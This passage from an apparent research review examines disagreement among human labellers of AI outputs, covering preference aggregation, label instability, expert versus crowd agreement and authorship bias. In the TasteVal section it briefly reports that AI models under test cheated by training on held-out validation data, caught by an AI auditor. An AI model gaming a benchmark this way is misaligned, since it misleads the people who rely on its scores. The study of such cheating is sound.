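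Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that most practical estimation methods cannot recover the spread of preferences from anonymous labels, however many there are. These methods can recover it if the data show which pairs of labels came from the same person, even when the two labels concern different questions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with one comparison per labeller, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per labeller are enough to distinguish them, under fairly mild assumptions.

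A stable choice can also come from an oversight, as when a wine judge always misses cork taint. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers so that labellers had to move a mouse over the words to read them. The labellers disproportionately skipped the later parts of the answers. A labeller who skips the last paragraph both times she compares a pair will miss any error there, and her repeated label will look like a preference.

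### What training does to the 40%

The reward gap of 0.41 is small, but training can turn it into a near-certainty. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(β × its score),

where β is larger when the penalty for changing the model is weaker. Suppose the model gave A and B equally often before training. The odds of A over B afterwards are e^(0.41β), which is 1.5^β. With β at 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the labels. With β at 5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β at 10, 98%.

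This does little harm if the 60% came from noise, because everyone slightly prefers A and nearly always gets it. But if it came from differences in taste, two people in five nearly always get the answer they like less.

Halpern and colleagues note that the developers of many prominent systems discard minority labels before fitting the reward model, by reducing several labels for a pair to a majority vote. A pair that split annotators 60 to 40 then enters the data in the same form as a pair on which everyone agreed.

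### Pooled labels as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the pooled scores measure when labellers differ in ways the data do not record. They call such differences "hidden context", which includes the labeller's identity, mood and instructions. They proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of labellers who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

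At the best fit, the formula's average predicted win rate for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the formula correctly described people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to labellers whose choices do not fit the formula.

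To see what the rule does with a third answer, suppose 60% of labellers rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although A beats each of its rivals by 60 to 40. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. Without C, A would have won, so the ranking of the two good answers depends on whether a worse one was in the comparison. The same problem arises with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different groups liked each option. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice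 for 136.

In this example, A's supporters also have a reason to lie. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned of this incentive, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a recent attempt to design a fitting method under which labellers gain little by lying.

Labels also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives college advice to school students, most of them from well-off families. Labellers from those families would rather not read about Pell Grants, American grants for poorer students. Suppose that including the information lowers the chatbot's usefulness by 1 point for each well-off student and raises it by 20 for each poorer student, and that 80% are well off. Including it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points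 (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone.

They also found hidden context in real training data. In one widely used dataset, some labellers had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Pooling their labels treated answers to two different questions as disagreement about one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model fitted only to the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time. The figure was 4% for a model fitted only to the harmlessness labels and 25% for one fitted to both.

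Borda counts tend to favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one mildly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, though they have the lowest average value. If labellers always picked the summary they liked more, medium ones would win 67% of their comparisons and the others 42%. But Shirali and colleagues assume noisier choices, under which medium summaries win only 50.3%. Medium summaries still wrongly rank first, but the gap in reward is so small that only very strong training would shift a model much towards them.

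### Whether a label records a preference at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers often don't have the preferences that all of these results assume. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question on different occasions gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion and wanted to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. They call a view a constructed preference if someone forms it only when asked and its direction depends on the wording. They distinguish both from artefacts, such as misreading the task, and from genuine preferences, which stay stable over time and across wordings.

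Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 44 of these pairs, in which the question and answer were exactly the same, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. But they based the classification largely on content, counting an unstable score as a non-attitude when the topic gave no basis for a preference. Their finding that trivial exchanges produce non-attitudes is therefore partly a result of how they classified the scores.

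In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it.

This instability affected the pooled result. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random error that averages away. Another explanation for the gap in scores is that someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward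 model.

These were scores, not choices between two answers, and a person in a generous mood may give both answers ten extra points and still prefer the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested comparisons more directly. Fifty people each chose one answer from each of 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they chose it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant praised an answer she had just rejected as "specific and accurate", though it contained factual errors. People can evidently defend a choice they didn't make, so a labeller's written reasons are poor evidence of a settled preference.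 The result is weaker evidence about whether the choice itself is stable, because the page did not show the two answers side by side. Noticing a swap required remembering the text, and someone can forget which answer she picked but pick it again if she sees both.

### Labels repeated after three days

Asking the same people again is a better test of whether their choices are stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

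| First judgement | Same answer preferred on the repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One answer "much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| One answer "slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

We would expect an overall agreement rate of 68% if everyone had identical tastes but picked their usual favourite only about four times in five (0.8² + 0.2²). Even a reward model with perfect information about everyone's usual favourites would then predict only about 80% of individual labels.

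With so few repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way for slight preferences and 13 for strong ones, so the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. A real difference is still plausible, since people should waver more when the options seem close. The researchers tested their models only on strong preferences because the slight ones were so inconsistent. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close decisions, where differences of taste may matter most.

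Each participant judged answers to her own questions, so no two people labelled the same pair. Repeated judgements by the same person therefore show how much of the variation is noise, but not how much of the rest is shared between people. Researchers have estimated the shared part for faces and paintings.

### Good answers that a single choice leaves out

A forced choice also doesn't record that both answers were good. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), by Chua, Lee and colleagues, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 questions on subjects where background might matter. Each question had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. Chua and colleagues give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

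For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), two or more answers each had the approval of at least two of the three people. Picking a single winner made the first answer look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 and 14 for the others. But a majority accepted the three answers almost equally often, on 79, 80 and 73 questions.

The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and is not evidence that they agreed on which ones were acceptable. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure does show that judging whether an answer is acceptable is different from judging which answer is best. Two answers may be on a par, in Chang's sense, and a label that records only the preferred answer leaves this out.

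A reward model can give two answers nearly equal scores, so it doesn't have to discard the runner-up. The runner-up is lost mainly when developers keep only the winning answer or train so strongly that a small difference in score determines which answer the trained model gives.

### The case for pooling

Much of the variation in labels is noise, and averaging is a good way to remove it. If 60% of all possible labels favour A, a sample of 100 will usually show between 50% and 70%, and a sample of 10,000 between 59% and 61%. Random mistakes also don't change the order of the answers, as long as labellers reverse fewer than half of their labels. If they reverse 10%, a 60% preference for A becomes 58% and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.32.

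Wu's experiments with real reward models fit this. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered a model's accuracy on new pairs by less than one percentage point. The gaps shrank much faster, halving when he reversed 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Errors on close pairs did more damage. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps removed most of the signal, though this was a harsh test, since labellers who were guessing would reverse only about half of those labels.

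Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the hidden differences spread people's opinions of every answer in the same way, a reward model trained on pooled labels does rank answers by their average value. Pooling goes wrong when some answers divide people much more than others, as with the grant information.

Even when the split is entirely a matter of taste, a product that doesn't know who is asking needs a default. Suppose 60% of users always prefer A, 40% always prefer B, and all of them care equally. A system that always gives A pleases 60% of users. One that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives people the answer they prefer only 52% of the time on average, though it seems fairer. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better than tailoring answers to each person when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

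Researchers disagree about how far pooling can fall short of the best average result. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate the ratio between the best average usefulness any system could achieve and what a given training method achieves in the worst case. They found that for RLHF this ratio can grow exponentially as labellers' choices become more decisive. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner". They analyse a version that limits extreme rewards, and focus on the mismatch between the answers labellers compared and those the model tended to give before training. Both papers concern worst cases, so neither shows how much a typical user loses.

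The argument for a default also depends on the labellers resembling the users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that aggregating labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not reveal society's preferences. If 60% of contractors prefer A but 60% of users prefer B, averaging more contractor labels only makes the developers more confident in the wrong default.

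The need for a default doesn't justify discarding information about who chose what. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having labellers repeat a small subset of the comparisons rather than all of them. If labellers contradict themselves, developers could collect more labels or treat the answers as equally good. If each labeller repeats her choice but they still disagree with one another, collecting more labels would only show how large the minority is, and developers would have to decide whether one default was good enough.

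## Where the people who label AI outputs agree

Few studies of labelling ask the same person to judge the same output twice. Most compare different people's judgements from a single round, so they measure how much labellers agree with each other but not whether each labeller is consistent. Still, agreement varies widely between tasks and between kinds of labeller, and these differences give some idea of what causes disagreement.

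### Crowd workers and experts on summaries

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected judgements of 1,600 news summaries, which 16 AI systems had written for the same 100 articles. Five crowd workers, hired through an online marketplace for small tasks, scored each summary from 1 to 5. So did three experts who had written research on automatic summarisation. They all used the same four criteria:

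- coherence, or whether the sentences build into an organised whole;
- consistency, or whether the article supports everything in the summary;
- fluency, or whether each sentence is grammatical and properly formatted;
- relevance, or whether the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, but it works for any number of judges and can count a near miss as partial agreement. Alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, so at first the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did. But the correlation between the two groups' average scores for each summary was close to zero, so the crowd workers were agreeing about something other than what the experts saw.

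*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data one criterion at a time, comparing the crowd's median score with the experts'. The experts had already revised some of their scores.

| Criterion | Alpha between crowd and experts |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.06 |
| Consistency | −0.35 |
| Fluency | −0.39 |

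Alpha also falls when one group is stricter than the other, so the negative values don't mean that the crowd ranked the summaries in the opposite order to the experts. The experts' median score for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. A correlation isn't affected by that difference in strictness, so the correlation near zero is better evidence that the crowd's scores had little relation to what the experts had noticed.

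The crowd workers seem to have scored all four criteria from one general impression. Haldar and colleagues treated each group's scores on two different criteria as if they came from two judges. Alpha between criteria averaged 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts, whose coherence scores went together with relevance and consistency scores with fluency. One summary, about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover, repeated the word "camera" three times in a row but got its facts right. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, and the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Someone who marks down a summary's accuracy because its grammar is bad has misapplied the criterion through a lack of skill or attention, not a difference of taste.

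The experts' agreement later rose from 0.41 to 0.71, but they were no longer judging independently. In a second round, each expert rechecked any score that differed from a colleague's by more than two points if the other two experts were within a point of each other. If scores were that far apart without this pattern, all three experts rechecked them. They could see one another's scores while doing so. Fabbri and colleagues encouraged them to stay critical, but acknowledged that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average. Some revisions must have corrected slips, as intended, but others may have been deference to a majority of two, and readers cannot tell from the scores which were which. The 0.41 figure is therefore the better measure of how far experts agree when they work alone. Even after the revisions, the experts disagreed most about relevance and coherence, which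 depend more on judgement than grammar and factual accuracy do.

Other researchers have had mixed results with crowd workers. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports agreement of about zero in earlier experiments with the same four criteria. The annotators struggled to tell the criteria apart, so the researchers kept only coherence and consistency. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a dataset in which the majority vote of three crowd workers agreed with one expert at a kappa of 0.86. That check covered only 20 summaries, but it suggests that crowd workers can do as well as an expert when the task suits them.

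### What lay raters miss in emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. They distinguished three things a reply can do: soothe the person, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorse the person's account of what happened and who was to blame.

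Two raters with clinical training scored 60 of the replies. Ninety-four American adults without such training scored those 60 and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply.

| Comparison | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The first and third rows are weighted kappas, which give partial credit when raters' scores are close but not identical. The second row is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. The two measures are similar enough for a rough comparison.

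Trained raters agreed far more than lay raters on all three behaviours, and both groups found endorsement the hardest to judge. The figure of 0.40 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). It may also overstate agreement, because Chi and colleagues chose replies with both high and low endorsement, and a wide range raises the figure.

The lay raters often missed endorsement that the trained raters saw. Both trained raters marked a form of endorsement as present in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters spotted it in only 18 (60%). When both trained raters marked it as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. This looks more like a lack of training than a difference of taste, since the raters were judging whether a reply did something, not whether it was good.

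The lay raters' overall ratings did not reflect the difference either. Chi and colleagues had the model answer each post once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The friend's replies endorsed more and reframed less, but lay raters found the two almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who collected only preference labels from lay raters would probably not learn that the replies differed in this way.

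Whether endorsement is a fault is a separate question. Chi and colleagues accept that a person who really has been mistreated may need endorsement, and they did not measure how the replies affected anyone's mood or behaviour.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Psychiatrists rating the quality of replies can disagree much more than Chi and colleagues' trained raters did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, addiction and suicidal thoughts. They practised and compared scores in a 90-minute session, then worked alone, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

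The intraclass correlation between individual psychiatrists ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries" (how clearly the reply stated the limits of an AI system) to 0.30 for active listening. It was 0.20 for both empathy and clinical correctness. The average of all three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of at most 0.56 on any criterion. They disagreed more about replies to suicidal messages (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about replies concerning ADHD (0.46 points).

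Jafari and colleagues then interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that they held different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that could not. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, information that is usually unavailable to an AI system. Jafari and colleagues regard all three approaches as legitimate, and argue that averaging the psychiatrists' ratings produces a score that represents nobody's clinical judgement. They think more training in using the scale would only teach the psychiatrists to conform.

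C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. C explained that a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional to score high. A required only that a reply not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. C applied the same standard throughout, so the low scores were not due to carelessness.

But the psychiatrists' disagreement over boundaries is also partly about what the question meant. They would probably agree on whether a reply contains an explicit reminder, because anyone can check. If the criterion had covered only that, agreement on it would have been high, and the remaining dispute would have been about how much the reminder should count. Two editors can disagree in the same way when they give a text the same scores for clarity and accuracy but weight the two differently.

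For the other criteria, there is weaker evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed because their philosophies differed. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. The psychiatrists also described their philosophies after finishing the ratings, and people can give fluent reasons even for choices they never made. The replies may also have been similar in quality. The psychiatrists' scores typically differed from their shared average by only about half a point, much like those of the Norwegian grant reviewers who gave the closest scores and had the lowest correlation.

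Jafari and colleagues say that 5 was the best score on every criterion, but when they describe C as the strictest judge, they treat higher scores on the two harm criteria as meaning more harm. C's average scores on those criteria were the highest of the three, at 4.7 and 4.8. If 5 was the best score, C was the most lenient judge of harm, so no psychiatrist was consistently the strictest.

### Writing judged with and without detailed instructions

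One of the highest figures for agreement comes from writing, though writing seems to leave even more room for taste than psychiatry. In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with backgrounds in writing to score Chinese texts by AI models, including stories, speeches and contracts. The annotators trained on written guidelines, then scored nine texts for each of 221 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. Two people scored each text. Kappa was 0.71 and the correlation 0.87.

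Two features of the study would have raised agreement. The nine texts came from models of very different ability, and texts that vary widely in quality are easier to rank. Feng and colleagues also asked the five annotators who had agreed most with the others to recheck all the scores. If the kappa comes from the rechecked scores, it overstates how much the annotators agreed on their own.

In another part of the project, experts chose the best of four texts, one by a professional writer and three by AI models. Two experts made the same choice for 96.7% of the 1,302 instructions. They preferred the professional's text about 89.5% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 80.5% of the instructions by chance. The kappa is therefore about (0.967 − 0.805) / (1 − 0.805), or 0.83, which is still very high. But Feng and colleagues had already removed the weaker human texts, so the experts were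 comparing selected professional work with unselected output from older models. The experts may also have recognised which text a person had written.

Detailed guidelines can produce agreement. Judges for a related benchmark, *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had to look for a strong opening and a "profound" ending, avoid rewarding disorderly lists, and set their personal preferences aside. A judge who likes stories that simply stop would have to mark them down. Agreement under such guidelines partly reflects the style they prescribe. It shows that people can apply the standard, but they might not have chosen it themselves.

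Results vary more when judges receive less instruction. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon, describes an experiment in which 28 writers from creative writing programmes and three AI models imitated passages by 50 acclaimed authors. Expert and lay readers then compared the results without knowing who had written what. When the models worked from prompts alone, experts preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. When the models had further training on an author's complete works, experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The 131 lay readers preferred the AI versions in both cases.

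These percentages put a lower limit on how often experts agree. If 82.7% of independent choices favour the human version, two experts choosing between the same texts will agree at least 71% of the time on average (0.827² + 0.173²). At 62%, the minimum is only 53%. So the experts must have largely agreed when the AI versions were clearly worse, but after the models improved, the overall split no longer implied much agreement. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), measured agreement directly. Experts agreed moderately well, and more about which passage captured the author's style than about which was better written. Lay readers hardly agreed on either question.

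Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu found a similar effect when the gap between texts was larger in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025). They trained a reward model on professional writers' edits of AI text, then asked nine experienced writers to compare texts the model had scored. The writers preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point.

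*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The texts in each pair were matched for accuracy and length, so they differed only in more subjective qualities. Standard reward models picked the text that people preferred 52.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing did so 81.8% of the time, so the preferences were not random. The standard models had probably learned to reward correctness and other qualities that the matching held equal.

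### What people believe about who wrote a text

If experts can recognise human writing, some of their agreement may come from favouring it. Researchers can test this by changing the name attached to a text without changing the words.

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (2025), Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin tested how authorship labels affect which text people prefer. They used passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 different ways, and GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. Some of the 556 participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped. Labels shifted people's choices towards the text labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points. The shift was 34.3 points among 13 AI models given the same task.

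In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found a similar bias with poems. Participants who believed that an AI system had written a poem rated it lower on most qualities than those who believed a person had written it, regardless of who the real author was. Most participants were not experts in poetry, and they tended to mistake the AI poems for human ones.

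This bias can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement, just as a jury's shared prejudice about musicians' appearance can. Hiding the author's name only partly helps, because labellers may guess from the style. It is not always a mistake to care who wrote something, since a reader may value a poem about grief partly because someone felt the grief. But the words of Queneau's exercises did not change with the label, so a person who judged only the prose should have made the same choice each time.

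### Professional work and medicine

Experienced professionals often disagree about which piece of work is better overall, even for documents such as legal briefs and engineering plans, whose clear purpose should reduce differences in how people weight their merits. For GDPval (2025), OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, averaging 14 years' experience, to compare work by AI models with work by a human professional in their field, without knowing which was which. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If each side won half the comparisons and there were no ties, 71% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

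HealthBench, which OpenAI also released in 2025, uses narrower questions. A group of 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations, such as whether the reply recommends emergency care. Physicians then marked whether replies met some widely applicable criteria. OpenAI compared their marks with those of an automated grader, GPT-4.1, on a scale where random marking scores about 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1. The grader scored 0.71 overall, and in five of the seven themes it matched the physicians better than the average physician did. Doctors' answers therefore differ considerably, even on a yes-or-no question about one criterion.

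*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that which physician gave the mark explained only 2.4% of the variation, so few physicians were consistently stricter or more lenient than the rest. The three psychiatrists were very different in this respect. Most of the variation was specific to particular cases, and neither the physicians' specialties nor the wording of the criteria explained it. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and to disagree about those in between. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from a lack of information, which clearer conversations could reduce.

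### Predicting an expert from her stated criteria

If an expert's verdicts follow from standards she can state, someone who knows those standards should be able to predict the verdicts. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts from industry and language research. The experts had scored business proposals based on patents, giving separate scores for technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need, market size and competitive advantage. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each score and their reasoning about some examples.

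Lin and colleagues used this information to train a small AI model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate each expert in turn. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

| What the model had to go on | Average accuracy across the nine experts |
|---|---|
| The proposal and a description of what to score | 16% |
| Some of the expert's scores and her background | 29% |
| The same, with her stated criteria | 26% |
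| The same, with her criteria and reasoning | 24% |
| Ordinary further training on her scores | 33% |

Adding the experts' stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after the scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations.

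The model is an equally plausible explanation. Lin and colleagues inserted the criteria with a technique developed for changing single facts in a model, and a small model may be unable to turn several paragraphs about standards into a score. A fairer test would give the criteria to another human expert or a much stronger model. Spangher and colleagues have better evidence for unspoken standards, because they found that written criteria missed part of what mathematicians reward and that other models learned some of that part from the texts.

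The experts were also hard to predict because they often changed their scores. When they scored some of the proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 25% had fallen by one point and 37.5% had risen by one. These percentages are only a rough guide, since they would fit a sample as small as eight scores. If an expert's two scores are independent draws from the same distribution and match 37.5% of the time, even a perfect model of her would predict between 37.5% and 61% of her scores exactly (the upper limit is the square root of 0.375). The best method predicted 33%, which is not very far below that range.

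Accuracy also depended on what the experts were scoring. It averaged 36% for technical validity, 34% for market size and 33% for specificity, but 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for need and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute this to subjectivity, arguing that a proposal's text determines the first three scores more than the last three. Market size doesn't fit that explanation well, because estimating it usually takes outside knowledge, as they say earlier. Subjectivity also can't explain an accuracy as low as 4%, because on a scale of ten points or fewer, always guessing the expert's most common score would be right at least 10% of the time. The model must have been using the wrong part of the scale, so the 4% is weak evidence about whether people can judge innovation consistently.

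### Single criteria, clear failures and overall preference

If experts differ mainly in how they weight criteria, they should agree more on individual criteria and clear failures than on which of two good works is better. The studies give this some support, but their figures are hard to compare.

| Judges | What they judged | Number of items | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five crowd workers | News summaries, four criteria | 1,600 | Alpha | 0.49 |
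| Three summarisation experts, before revising | News summaries, four criteria | 1,600 | Alpha | 0.41 |
| Two clinically trained raters | Emotional support, three behaviours | 60 | Weighted kappa | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Three psychiatrists | Mental health replies, eight criteria | 360 | Intraclass correlation | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Two trained annotators | Chinese writing, quality from 1 to 5 | 1,989 | Kappa | 0.71 |
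| Two writing experts | Chinese writing, best of four | 1,302 | Percentage | 96.7% |
| Two professionals in the same field | Work documents, overall preference | 220 tasks | Percentage | 71% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different measures. One set of scores for Chinese writing produced both a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87. Correcting for chance turns the percentages of 96.7% and 71% into kappas of roughly 0.83 and 0.42. Alpha and the kind of intraclass correlation used for the psychiatrists also fall when one judge is stricter than another. Every measure in the table, including the raw percentages, tends to be higher when the items differ more in quality.

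The prediction about single criteria is unreliable as a general rule. The psychiatrists agreed less on each of their eight criteria than the Chinese annotators did on overall quality. Within studies, agreement varied by criterion. Trained raters agreed twice as well about soothing as about endorsement, and the summarisation experts disagreed less about fluency than about relevance. Agreement seems to be highest when the criterion names something people can find in the text, such as a repeated word or a factual error, and lower when judges have to decide how much of something is enough, as with the psychiatrists' criterion of boundaries. Judges can disagree about that second kind of criterion as much as they do about overall quality.

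A proper test would have the same judges score the same items on the criteria and on overall quality. The comparison of literary imitations comes closest, and its experts agreed more about style than about overall quality. But the style question was whether a passage resembled a particular author's writing, which readers could check against the original, so it was not simply one part of quality.

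There is stronger evidence that people agree more when the difference in quality is large. Experts nearly always picked the same text when they compared a selected professional piece with weaker AI writing. Professional writers agreed with the reward model's ranking more often when its scores were further apart, and physicians agreed most about replies at either extreme. A difference can be large without a clear failure, since the AI texts that lost to professional writing were often competent and the physicians agreed about very good replies as well as very bad ones. The physicians also marked one criterion at a time, so differences in how they weighted the criteria could not have affected their marks. These results fit Hume's explanation, that people disagree when merits are nearly equal, at least as well as they fit the idea that experts weight the same merits differently.

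## Ways to train and grade AI when agreement is partial

If labellers disagree because some of them missed an error, developers can point it out or hire people who would have noticed it. Neither step helps when labellers want different things, and a method that produces agreement anyway may only hide the difference. Developers and researchers have tried several ways of using judgements that people partly agree on, and each suits some causes of disagreement better than others.

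### Checking against outcomes

Some disputes about quality are disputes about what will happen, and developers can settle them by running a test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for the choice of experiments, which researchers often call a matter of taste. It gave AI models eight open-ended problems in machine learning, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI model, the same one every time, wrote the code, so the tested model's programming skill had little effect on its score. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for up to 40 hours and was scored on how well its final product did on hidden test data.

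Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits. The grading compared the computing each model needed to reach a score with what the best human attempt at that problem needed, so nobody had to agree on which experiments looked promising. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

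Outcome checks suit disagreement that comes from missing information, because they can show that a majority was wrong. What Jaffe and Sherburn call taste is closer to skill, because an experiment that leads to a worse score is a worse choice for anyone who wants a high score, whatever they enjoy. TasteVal also supplies the problems in advance, so it does not test the choice of which problems are worth solving, which leaves more room for differences in values.

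A clear target may also have helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two models on four problems, the models' multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their usual level. With so few problems, neither drop was statistically significant.

A known target also makes cheating more likely. An AI auditor checked every submission, and the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading models.

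Much writing has no measurable outcome apart from what readers think of it. A developer can test whether people understand an explanation, but no such test will show whether a poem is good.

### Rubrics for automatic graders

A rubric, a written list of criteria, can reduce disagreement between judges who overlook things or interpret the task differently. It can also set how much each criterion counts, so that every judge gives clarity the same weight.

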